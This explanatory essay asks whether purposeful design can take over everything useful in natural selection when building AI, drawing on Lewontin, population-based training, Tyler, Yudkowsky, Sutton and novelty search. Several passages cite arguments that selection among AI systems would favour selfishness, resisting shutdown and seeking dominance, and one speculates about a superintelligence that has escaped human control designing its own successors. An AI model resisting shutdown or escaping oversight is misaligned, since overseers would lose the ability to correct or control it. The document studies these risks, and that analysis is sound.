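# Can design absorb every useful mechanism of natural selection in building advanced AI?

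## Natural selection, design, and what absorbing one into the other would mean

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences among its members affect their survival and reproduction. Nobody chooses the survivors. Design is making something for a purpose, guided by a model of how it will work. Natural selection produced the human mind, the only general intelligence known before artificial intelligence (AI). The engineers who build AI systems have purposes and at least a partial model of what they are building.

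Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether design can take over everything useful in natural selection. Some argue that purposeful design already includes experiment, since a designer can vary, test and keep what works, and can also use foresight. Others argue that because selection has no goal and never stops, it produces a variety of forms that people working towards a purpose may never reach.

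The answer matters for AI safety. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that, in the wild, an instinct for self-preservation and for gathering resources helps an animal leave more descendants in nearly all circumstances, so selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition among AI systems to favour selfish traits too. If developers can take the useful parts of selection and leave the rest, they need not expose AI systems to the process that produced selfishness along with intelligence.

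### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process according to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, states three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
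2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations.

While these hold, Lewontin writes, the population will evolve. He allows any mechanism of inheritance, cultural as well as genetic, and does not require organisms to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

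He also leaves open who or what determines success or failure. In experiments he cites as an example, Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to copy RNA molecules in a test tube, and copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original type doubled in number every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Over 41 minutes, the original would double ten times and the mutant about twenty, giving the mutant a lead of more than a thousandfold. The mutations were undirected, but people decided what would count as success by choosing the inhibitor.

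The simplest mathematical model of selection has the same gap. Let a population contain two types, A and B, with A making up a fraction $p$, and let their average numbers of offspring be $W_A$ and $W_B$. If both types copy themselves exactly, the fraction of A in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}.$$

If A starts at 10 percent and leaves twice as many offspring as B, its share rises to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 percent in four generations. The formula has no term for the cause of the twofold advantage, so the result is the same whether the advantage comes from a drought or from a kennel owner who breeds only from gentle dogs.

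New variants need not arise at random, either. In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith points out that neither Darwin's summary nor Lewontin's requires this, and that new variants may even tend towards useful traits. Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions therefore still hold in AI when engineers propose the variants and set the criteria of success. A process that meets the conditions could be blind selection, deliberate design or some mixture. Domestication, in which someone else controls which individuals reproduce, meets them as fully as evolution in the wild does.

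### Degrees between blind evolution and design

Lewontin's list also has a technical weakness, because a population can meet all three conditions and still not change. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of two large and two small individuals in which the large ones leave more offspring and offspring tend to resemble their parents. If inheritance is loose enough that a large parent sometimes has a small child, the next generation can again consist of two large and two small individuals. Change therefore depends on how faithfully offspring inherit traits, as well as on whether they inherit them at all.

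Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats such matters of degree as dimensions. A "Darwinian space" is a diagram, usually a cube, that places each population according to how strongly it has certain properties. In the reviews that Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) published under the book's title, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes what happens when a value is low. If the fidelity of heredity is low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate. If success depends little on an individual's own character, it is mostly a matter of luck, and the population drifts. If small changes cause large, erratic jumps in success, gradual improvement cannot reach the best arrangements, so the population gets stuck on poor ones. Abundance of variation and intensity of competition are further dimensions, and Godfrey-Smith does not claim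 the list is complete.

Populations can move through this space over time. The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled organisms that competed with one another. Inside the body, whether a cell leaves descendants depends largely on its location and much less on its own traits. Godfrey-Smith calls such a shift "de-Darwinizing".

Dennett then adapted the cube in a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they*, relabelling its axes as how much comprehension a process involves, whether control is local or global, and whether search is random or directed. He put blind trial and error in one corner and intelligent human designers, such as Alan Turing and the architect Antoni Gaudí, in the opposite corner. Boatbuilding falls between them. Dennett cites the French philosopher Alain's remark that builders of Breton fishing boats copy the ones that come back. Any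 theories the builders have about hulls may speed up improvement a little, but the boats improve even if every theory is wrong, because bad boats are lost at sea and don't get copied.

In *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, Dennett doubts that anyone designs without any search. He rejects Picasso's boast that he did not search but found, saying it was untrue of Picasso and is untrue of everybody. If Dennett is right, every designer does some trial and error, and the dispute is over how much trial and error foresight can replace.

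Boudry and Friederich consider AI development far from typical Darwinian evolution. Developers copy ideas from other companies, which mixes the lines of descent, and they sometimes replace a whole system at once. Most importantly, they direct the process at two levels, by proposing variants they expect to work and by deciding which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think control over selection matters more, since even random variation produces quite different results when an intelligent selector sets the criteria. But their argument is about which traits emerge, not whether a directed process can be as inventive as a blind one. Answering that second question requires examining the individual mechanisms of natural selection.

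### The mechanisms in dispute

"Selection" covers several things that a designer might or might not be able to take over:

- *Variation*: new variants appear, either blindly or because something predicts that they will help.
- *Testing in a real environment*: each variant meets the world itself, and any flaw in a designer's model of the world makes no difference to the result.
- *Selective retention*: successful variants persist and multiply while others disappear.
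- *Recombination*: sex brings genes from two parents together in new combinations. Companies do something similar when they merge features of rival products.
- *Many lineages in parallel*: separate lines of descent try different things at the same time.
- *An environment that changes with the population*: Lewontin remarks that the fitness of a type commonly depends on which other types are around, so one type's success alters the test for the rest.
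- *No goal*: a trait spreads for the advantage it gives now, whatever it may lead to later.
- *No stopping point*: change continues as long as the conditions hold, although a population can settle into a stable balance.

Retention can make new useful variations more likely, as well as preserving old ones. The botanist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve" because a sieve cannot create what passes through it, but Godfrey-Smith answers that selection amplifies as well as filters. Suppose the last mutation needed for an eye occurs in one birth in a million, and works only in animals that already have every other part. If ten such animals are born in each generation, the average wait is 100,000 generations. If selection has made them common and a million are born in each generation, the average wait is about one generation. Mutation still produces the last part, but selection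 has multiplied the animals in which that part can complete the eye. A designer who wants this benefit has to maintain many half-finished candidates before knowing which will matter.

Some writers think this list is too short. Kevin Kelly argues in *Out of Control* that natural selection alone falls far short of explaining life's complexity, and that a creative artificial evolution would also need exchanges between separate lineages, mutations steered by the environment, changes to whole clusters of parts at once, and a built-in bias towards certain forms. Engineers are good at steering mutations, so Kelly's additions partly favour design.

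The last two entries on the list pose another problem because they are absences. A designer can copy a mechanism, but it is less clear how someone with a purpose could copy the lack of one.

### Three meanings of "absorb"

People who say that design can absorb selection may mean any of three claims.

The claim that design can absorb natural selection may mean that designers can use selection as a tool. Plant breeders do this when they irradiate seeds, grow the mutants and keep the useful ones. The process relies on variation and selection, but the breeders own the field and decide which plants count as useful.

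They may mean that designers can use other means to *match* what selection achieves. For example, a geneticist who edits a gene directly may obtain a trait that would have taken a breeder many generations of crossing.

Or they may mean that design can make selection *unnecessary*, so developers could stop running it and lose nothing. Boatbuilders would be in this position if they could calculate from a drawing which hulls would survive every storm.

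Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others. If designers regularly use selection, that is, if anything, evidence that they still need it. Design that matches selection in one case may not match it in untried cases, and a match that needs a thousand times the resources would hardly make selection redundant. The safety argument also depends on which claim holds. A developer who has made selection unnecessary can avoid subjecting AI systems to it, whereas one who uses it still exposes candidate systems to selection and has to rely on the criteria being good.

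### How developers train a model, and a small example

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. People choose its architecture (how its parts connect), its training data, and its hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Gradient descent then sets the weights. A program measures the network's error, calculates which direction of change in the weights would reduce that error fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Some authors consider gradient descent itself a form of selection. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and engineers understand the finished network poorly, but people compare versions of the model and decide which to keep, develop and release.

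Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, put selection inside this procedure. For example, developers might start twenty training runs of the same network, each with different random starting weights and its own learning rate. After all twenty have trained by gradient descent for a while, a program scores them and replaces the worst five with copies of the best five, including their weights and learning rates. It then raises or lowers each copy's learning rate at random, and training resumes. The cycle repeats until the end of training, when the developers keep the top scorer. In the published method, the runs need not wait for one another. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, later used a version of the method to train a model that synthesises human speech.

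Copying distinguishes this from simply trying twenty settings. Jaderberg and colleagues show why with a toy problem. Two runs have to maximise $Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$ without knowing the formula, starting from $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = 0.9$. If their hyperparameters stay fixed, one run can improve only $\theta_0$ and the other only $\theta_1$, so each ends at $1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$. If one run copies the other's weights and continues with altered hyperparameters, it can reduce the value still at 0.9 and raise $Q$ towards 1.2.

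The twenty runs meet all of Lewontin's conditions because they vary, copies inherit from their originals, and the better runs leave more copies. But people designed the network, gathered the data, wrote the score and the replacement rule, and will decide when to stop. Gradient descent directs the variation in the weights, while the random changes to the learning rate are blind. The process counts as domestication by the biologists' criterion because the developers' program controls all the reproduction.

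Nobody designed the sequence of learning rates that the winning line went through. With only three possible rates and twenty rounds, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, and Jaderberg and colleagues note that picking a good one takes strong prior knowledge or many earlier runs. On a translation task, their method matched or beat schedules that people had tuned heavily. So the designers *used* selection successfully, and the hand-tuned schedules came close to *matching* it. This near match is weak evidence for foresight, because hand tuning is itself trial and error over successive training runs, and nothing in the result suggests that selection had become *unnecessary*.

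The example also leaves out much of what selection does in nature. Each copy has a single parent, so there is no recombination. The parallel lineages soon vanish. If every descendant of one run keeps outscoring the rest, that family grows to 2, 4, 8, 13, 18 and then all 20 runs within six rounds. The task does not change as the runs improve. Before training began, people fixed the score that determines which runs continue.

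## The case that design can take over everything useful in selection

The developers in the last example could have kept tuning each learning rate by hand, but they switched to selection, through copying and replacement, because it suited the problem. Some writers base a general argument on this freedom to choose. If designers can use selection whenever it helps and something else whenever it doesn't, then selection appears to offer nothing useful that designers can't obtain.

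### Tyler's argument from choice of method

In *Intelligent design and genetic algorithms*, the writer Tim Tyler compares two ways of searching for a solution. A genetic algorithm is a program that randomly mutates candidate solutions, recombines them and keeps those that score best. Tyler uses "intelligent design" to mean a search by an intelligent agent, such as an engineer, not creationism. The agent looks certain to win, since it can run a genetic algorithm or any other kind of search the problem demands.

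As premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. An intelligent designer can run a selection process.
2. The same designer can also run other kinds of search.
3. The designer can tell, well enough, which method suits the problem.
4. Therefore the designer will do at least as well as selection, less the cost of choosing a method and of any thinking the method requires.

Tyler doesn't state the third premise, but his argument depends on it, because a designer who regularly picked the wrong method would do worse than someone who knew only how to run a genetic algorithm.

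Let $V_s$ be the result to expect from selection, $V_1, \dots, V_n$ the results to expect from the other methods, and $c$ the cost of choosing and thinking. A designer who chooses well gets

$$\max(V_s, V_1, \dots, V_n) - c \;\ge\; V_s - c.$$

The inequality holds for any methods, because the largest number in a set is never smaller than any other member. It implies that designers can use selection as a tool and can match it when $c$ is small. Selection would be unnecessary only if some other method did at least as well on every problem, and no inequality can establish that.

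Tyler thinks other methods usually beat trial and error. He is answering the biologist Richard Dawkins, who said in a 1987 television documentary that trial and error is hard to beat on many complex problems and that computers can automate it. Tyler replies that the hopes for evolutionary optimisation have "pretty miserably failed" to come true. Engineers turn to it in the rare cases where they can score a solution but know little else about the problem, and it often works only on small problems that people can easily solve by other means. He calls random change a particularly stupid approach. *A New Kind of Evolution* describes how engineers instead make deliberate modifications and combine ideas from many sources in a single generation, whereas an animal combines its genes with those of one mate.

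Tyler offers no measurements of this failure, and population-based training is a partial counterexample. He could reply that it used blind variation only for a few settings that nobody knew how to calculate.

### What thinking costs

Tyler concedes that intelligence has a computational overhead, so a genetic algorithm may solve a problem before an intelligent agent has decided how to approach it.

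Suppose a designer has 1,000 units of computing to spend and needs a single success. A blind trial costs 1 unit and succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. An informed trial costs 20 units, because the designer thinks before testing, and succeeds 3 percent of the time. If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ trials is $1-(1-p)^n$. The budget pays for 1,000 blind trials or 50 informed ones:

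$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 86.5\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78.2\%.$$

Blind search is more efficient here because an informed trial is fifteen times as likely to succeed but uses twenty times the resources. The informed method becomes more efficient only if its success rate rises above about 3.9 percent. As a rule of thumb, when success is rare, an informed method is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by at least the same factor as it raises the resources used per trial.

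Choosing between the methods also uses part of the budget. A designer who uses 100 units to work out that blind trials are better has 900 left, and the chance of success falls to 83.5 percent. If the decision takes 240 units, the chance falls to 78.2 percent, and the designer might as well have started on informed trials without deliberating.

Tyler expects the overhead to outweigh the benefit in only a tiny fraction of cases once machines are superintelligent. Whether he is right depends heavily on the resources each test takes. In the example, an informed trial takes 19 units of thought and 1 unit of testing. If a test takes 10 units instead, a blind trial takes 10 and an informed one 29. The budget then allows 100 blind trials, with an 18.1 percent chance of success, or 34 informed ones, with a 64.5 percent chance. The informed method does better once a test takes more than about 1.3 units.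 This supports Tyler's view where a test means training a large neural network, but it favours blind search where a program can score millions of candidates with little computation. Tyler also predicts that engineers will increasingly test designs in simulation. If they do, tests will take fewer resources, and thinking before each one will have to take fewer as well to keep its advantage.

An informed trial in this example still fails 97 times in 100. The psychologist Donald Campbell would have called it blind, because he held that anyone who goes beyond what is already known has to go blindly. Gary Cziko, who takes the same view, compares a scientist to someone feeling for a light switch in a dark room. Touching the wall reduces the search from three dimensions to two, and finding the moulding that leads to the switch reduces it to one, but the person still gropes until they find the switch.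 Tyler, in *Evolution Sees!*, objects that this stretches the word, because blindness means seeing nothing, whereas scientists only fail to see everything, as astronomers do when they cannot see the far side of the moon. Whether or not the trials count as blind, knowledge raised their success rate from 0.2 to 3 percent, and whether that gain was worthwhile depended on what it took to acquire the knowledge.

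### Evolution as the weaker optimisation process

Tyler's argument would hold even if thinking rarely helped, because the designer could still use a genetic algorithm. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the stronger claim that thinking helps enormously.

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats natural selection and human intelligence as two optimisation processes, meaning processes that hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce a vehicle, so anything that reliably produces cars has a good deal of optimising power. Natural selection also hits small targets, such as cats. But it takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a new complex design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

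Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes evolution as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero. Mutations alter the genome at its lowest level, one small piece at a time, and recombination is random. Evolution tests the whole organism, so an improved heart gives no advantage to an animal that dies young of something else. It also favours whatever worked in the past, without reasoning about which conditions may change. An engineer can test the heart separately, work out why it failed and prepare for conditions that no earlier design has faced.

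Selection's weakness is clearest when changes help together but do harm separately. Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five genes, each present in 20 percent of a population. Only one animal in 3,125 would inherit all five, so selection has to spread the parts one at a time, and each part has to be useful when it arrives. He gives the genetic code as a case where this fails. The code has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so reassigning a spare word to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins. But the reassignment would wreck any complex organism unless millions of other changes across its genome happened at once. Programmers routinely plan coordinated changes of this kind.

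Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds the freely rotating wheel, a highly efficient design that evolution has produced only a handful of times because half a wheel is seldom any use. He also cites standard results on how slowly beneficial mutations spread. A mutation with a fitness advantage of $s$ has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading through the whole population, which takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations in a population of $N$. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading to every member, and takes about 875 generations if it does. Yudkowsky concludes that engineers should find each stage of building an intelligence easier than natural selection did, though selection has a head start of many millions of years.

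Yudkowsky's examples are all things that engineers do well. A fair comparison would also count what selection does well, including the self-wiring and self-repairing systems that he credits to it. He concedes that evolution has probably put more total effort into the simpler levels of the human mind than a programming team of reasonable size could. He also writes that evolution finds a thousand separate small improvements far more easily than two that depend on each other. The wheel and the genetic code show that engineers can produce designs that selection cannot, but they don't show whether engineers can produce every design that selection has.

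Yudkowsky accepts selection as a tool for small, separate parts of an AI system, provided the designers have a clear measure of performance. Beyond that, he asks why anyone building an intelligence would use an unintelligent method. Part of the answer is that the intelligence has to exist first. He acknowledges that a weak AI system cannot contribute much to its own design, so human programmers have to do most of the work until it improves.

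After that, Yudkowsky expects designers to gain a further advantage, because they can improve the search for better designs as well as the designs themselves. Natural selection has only rarely changed how it works, as it did when sexual recombination appeared. An AI system that understood its own code could rewrite the procedure it uses to look for improvements. Yudkowsky thinks his analogies between evolution and such a system support qualitative predictions at best.

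*The Wonder of Evolution* argues that human designers shouldn't imitate evolution. It says evolution is remarkable because an unplanned process can design anything at all, and that a person who imitated it would be like a modern bacterium imitating the first molecule that copied itself. One reader objected in the comments that people work from imperfect models of the world, while evolution responds to the world itself, so evolution will always have a power that analysis lacks. Another replied that people are as much a part of reality as evolution is, and that having no model is a handicap because it makes planning impossible.

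The objection has some force against designers who work only on paper, but much less against Tyler's designer, who can build a prototype and try it in the world. However, real tests cost more than simulated ones, and a simulation contains its makers' mistakes about the world. A designer who simulates to save money gives up some of the accuracy that the reader admired in evolution.

### Blind selection in retreat

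The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue from history that people have been displacing natural selection, which for billions of years was the only process that could produce complex adaptations. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, and breeders control much of the livestock's reproduction. Infant mortality and then birth rates have fallen in country after country, which weakens selection among humans because it depends on high fertility combined with early death. People also now codify and redesign languages, legal systems and musical instruments, which once developed without much oversight.

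Boudry and Friederich reason that if human intelligence has already displaced blind selection to this extent, a much greater intelligence should displace it further. They ask why a superintelligent AI system would submit to a "bumbling process" when it could design its own successors. They think that even an AI system that had escaped human control would probably use explicit criteria to decide which of its features to develop and which to discard. They describe these ideas as tentative and speculative, and say that self-modification by AI is poorly understood.

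The trend is real, but it concerns who controls reproduction. A cattle breeder who chooses which bulls breed has displaced natural selection without being able to design a cow. The figure of 96 percent also covers only mammals, which are a small part of life, and leaves out insects, plants and bacteria. The superintelligence could refuse to undergo selection itself and still run selection on candidate designs, as breeders do with seeds. Its refusal would show that it preferred to stay in control, not that it had nothing left to learn from blind search.

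Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which AI programs learn by trial and error to obtain more reward), told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that "we're entering the age of design". Until now, he said, most of the interesting things in the world have been replicated, which means that "you can make copies of them, but you don't really understand them". Parents, for example, can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. In his view, the makers of designed intelligence do understand it, so they can change it in new ways and at new speeds. He expects AI systems to design further AI systems until everything comes about "by design and construction rather than by replication".

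In his slides *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton gives his reasons for expecting designers to outdo biology. Designers can use materials that were never available to evolution, try things much faster, and escape local minima, which are designs that no small change will improve even though a very different design would be better. In a talk abstract, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as possibly the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

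By Sutton's own definition, however, today's large neural networks look more like replicated things than designed ones, because their makers can copy them perfectly but don't understand them well. Boudry and Friederich compare this to breeding before modern genetics, when people could improve a crop without knowing the mechanism, and a new potato variety sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

Sutton has a partial answer, because he does not want people to design the contents of a mind. His slides distinguish design, in which engineers build in their own ideas of how thinking works, from "meta-design", in which they devise only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to computation and data. He thinks the history of AI shows that meta-design works better in the long run. The Tech (2026), reporting on a lecture at MIT, quotes him as seeking a mind that "contains nothing specific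 to the world". Engineers would understand how such a mind learns without having to understand everything it has learned. But in this version of the age of design, most of the mind's abilities come from trial and error, including much of what people once hoped to design.

### Selection with a goal and a finish

All these arguments assume that the selection a designer runs is the same process as natural selection. They differ in at least two ways. Someone running a genetic algorithm has to choose a criterion for success and has to stop at some point, if only because the money runs out, whereas natural selection has no chosen criterion and no end. Tyler's first premise is therefore true of selection in general but doubtful for natural selection.

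One answer, suggested by Yudkowsky's account, is that natural selection does have a criterion, because it implicitly favours more efficient replicators. A designer could adopt the same criterion without having to score anything. It would be enough to write programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, give them limited memory to compete for, and leave them alone.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems competing freely for survival over many generations would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes more robots. The designers of such a park would reproduce nature's lack of a chosen goal by giving up their say over which traits emerge. They would then lose the control that leads people concerned about safety to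 prefer design.

Tyler, in *Self-Directed Evolution*, imagines a single large agent that controls its own evolution. It would have no competitors, would not age or die, and would continually reinvent itself. Trial and error would continue inside it, much of it in simulation, without killing or injuring any sentient being. The agent would not need a stopping point, but it would still have goals. Tyler thinks it could choose goals quite unlike those of living things, though he guesses it would probably keep much the same ones as the evolved system before it. He also expects conflict inside the agent to die away. The parallel lineages might disappear too, so the agent would have to maintain that variety on purpose.

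A third answer is that lacking a goal isn't useful. Sutton told Patel that without a goal, nothing counts as better or worse. He was talking about language models, but the point would apply to any search, because if nothing counts as better, there is no improvement for design to take over. Researchers who work on novelty search, which rewards candidates for being new, cite experiments to dispute this.

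### Recognising what is useful

In nature, a useful trait spreads without anyone having to notice that it is useful. Designers who run a selection process have to notice the trait themselves or write a test that detects it. If they miss it, they might throw away exactly what they needed.

Tyler admits that this is hard. People may know what they mean by a robust or maintainable program and still be unable to express it as a score, and when the score leaves something out, the search often returns a brittle or incomprehensible solution. In the earlier example, if the designer's test misses half of the useful results, the chance that a blind trial yields a recognised success falls from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of finding at least one in 1,000 trials falls from 86.5 percent to 63.2 percent.

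Tyler replies that the difficulty affects every automated search, so it is no reason to prefer genetic algorithms. He also expects it to shrink, because intelligent machines will run the tests and interpret the results themselves, without a fixed formula. The first reply is correct about methods that people run, but it does not remove natural selection's advantage, since natural selection needs no formula. The second reply is a forecast about machines' judgement. A machine may be able to see that a program is badly organised without a definition of good organisation, but it is less clear that it could see the value of something whose use depends on inventions that do not yet exist.

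Yudkowsky would point out that selection can't foresee future value either, yet his own example of a flying squirrel shows how far it can get without foresight. Squirrels that jump between trees get some lift from the shape of their bodies, so selection for longer jumps produced animals that glide, and in ten million years their descendants might have wings. An engineer who wanted a flying animal and scored every squirrel on flight would have given the first good jumpers zero. One with enough foresight would have kept them, but the two sides disagree about how often designers have that much foresight.

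Yudkowsky also gives an example of how designers could easily misjudge what selection has made. The human brain appears to have special machinery for recognising faces, which an AI designer might reasonably leave out as something only a social primate needs. But evidence from people with brain damage suggests that the same machinery helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of any kind, so leaving it out could remove a general ability. Yudkowsky still thinks designers should simplify what evolution has produced, but with "a healthy dose of anxiety" about what they might be leaving out.

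## The case that search without a goal finds what design misses

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think that the more ambitious a search is, the more likely it is to discard candidates that would lead to its goal. An engineer who scored squirrels on flight would make this mistake. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) attributes the problem to the objective, the fixed measure a search uses to score candidates. An objective rewards resemblance to the final result, but that result often depends on stepping stones that don't resemble it, which are candidates that score poorly themselves but lead to a later success.

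Lehman and Stanley's simplest example is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. A search that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would reject pushing them together, the one move that helps. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide the search.

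Natural evolution has no such score. Lehman and Stanley point out that a new form persists in nature if it meets the minimal requirement of living long enough to reproduce. A new way of life can even help an organism by letting it avoid competition. Lineages therefore accumulate forms that turn out to be steps toward later ones, although nobody set a goal.

But selection also destroys stepping stones that are harmful on their own, as in Yudkowsky's example of the genetic code. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that selection explains the growth of complexity and think strong selection can hold it back. Lehman and Stanley call this view controversial. If it is right, some of what people admire in natural selection happens where selection is weak.

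### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, novelty search, gives a candidate no credit for approaching the goal. It gives credit for behaving differently from earlier candidates:

1. The program creates a population of simple neural networks and lets each one control a robot.
2. It records what each robot did as a list of numbers, called its behaviour. The experimenter decides beforehand what the numbers measure.
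3. It compares each behaviour with the most similar ones in the current population and in an archive, which stores earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
4. It adds a robot to the archive if the robot's novelty passes a threshold.
5. It breeds the next generation from the most novel robots, with mutations, and returns to the second step.

The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

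$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

With $k = 3$, a robot whose nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2, and a robot whose nearest neighbours are 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. The second robot gets more offspring. As its descendants fill the space around it, the scores there fall and the search moves elsewhere.

Suppose the robot has two legs and cannot yet walk. An objective that rewards distance favours whichever robot falls furthest forward, and falling forward probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling. Once the archive contains the common ways to fall, a robot can do something new only by staying upright for a while, and eventually by taking steps.

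Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search doesn't have to try everything, which would take far too long. A vast number of different networks produce the same behaviour, and the laws of physics and the shape of the robot limit what it can do. They also paired novelty search with NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

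### A maze and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze within a fixed time. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of NEAT scored robots by how close they finished to the goal, using $f = b - d$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. Another scored them by novelty, based only on where each robot stopped. A third chose parents at random.

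Suppose $b$ is 300. A robot that drives into a dead end 20 units from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall, scores 280. A robot that starts along the correct route, which first leads away from the goal, might stop 150 units away and score 150. The search for closeness breeds from the robot in the dead end, while novelty search breeds from the robot on the correct route once many robots have ended in the dead end.

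| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, the search for closeness succeeded but took three times as many trials as novelty search. In the hard maze, it did no better than choosing parents at random. Each failed run used 250,000 trials. Counting those runs, the search for closeness needed more than 3 million trials per solution, while novelty search needed about 42,000.

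Removing two outer walls nearly eliminated the advantage, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. In a closed maze, a robot has to learn to steer round walls before it can reach anywhere new. In the open version, it can leave the maze and find a new stopping place by setting off in a slightly different direction, without learning to navigate the maze.

The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot with no built-in rhythm or symmetry. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for walkers bred for distance. The single best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best one bred for distance covered 6.8 metres. More than 40 percent of the runs that rewarded distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. However, the novelty measure used more information than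 the distance score, because it recorded the robot's position every second instead of only at the beginning and the end. Lehman and Stanley say that adding the intermediate positions to the distance score would have favoured a particular style of walking.

### Choosing which differences count

Novelty search relies on some knowledge of the task, because someone has to choose the behaviour measure. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure has to suit the task and should capture the differences in behaviour that the experimenter wants to distinguish. In the maze, the goal was a place and the measure recorded places. Counting left turns would also have made no reference to the goal, but it would probably have been useless.

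That knowledge can be crude. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the hard maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Novelty search solved the maze consistently even with a grid of four squares. The worst grid, with sixteen squares, made it about three times slower. When they instead tracked each robot's position at 200 moments, which gives 400 numbers per robot, novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly as before. A large behaviour space is therefore not always a problem, and the open maze was harder because robots could be new there without learning anything useful.

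Novelty search did worse when its measure of behavior did not distinguish stepping stones from dead ends. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, a robot in a dead end counted the same as one equally far away on the correct route, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. They suggest that in very open tasks, the search could reward novelty only among candidates that meet some minimal requirement, like the requirement in nature that organisms reproduce.

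A defender of design could say that the goal-directed search lost because it used a bad score. Anyone with a map could measure distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, and the score would no longer lead the search into many of the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley would answer that designing such a score requires identifying the stepping stones first, which may be impossible when the goal is ambitious. That is plausible, but the maze experiment can't establish it, because a person can see the whole route through a maze.

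### Survival as the only test

A closer imitation of nature would also drop the novelty score. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, bred neural networks with no reward. Each network occupies one cell in a row. At every time step, it has some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. A network disappears when it reaches a condition the experimenters defined as death. Networks that last longer leave more copies.

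In one task, a network had to balance a pole on a cart and died if the pole tipped too far. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its copies soon filled the row.

Video games gave stranger results. In Space Invaders, killing the last alien ends the game and the network's life, so the surviving networks destroyed every alien except one and then dodged its fire. In Pong, they found a position where the paddle could stay still forever while the opponent kept returning the ball to it. In a boxing game, Schmidgall and Hays tried two definitions of death. When falling behind on points was fatal, the networks scored just enough to stay ahead and let the clock run down. When a single punch was fatal, they stood in a corner and jabbed, and the computer-controlled opponent kept walking into the punches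 and backing away.

The experimenters never wrote an objective, but they changed how the networks boxed by changing what counted as death. A designer who replaces a score with a rule for survival still strongly influences what evolves, but may find the result harder to predict.

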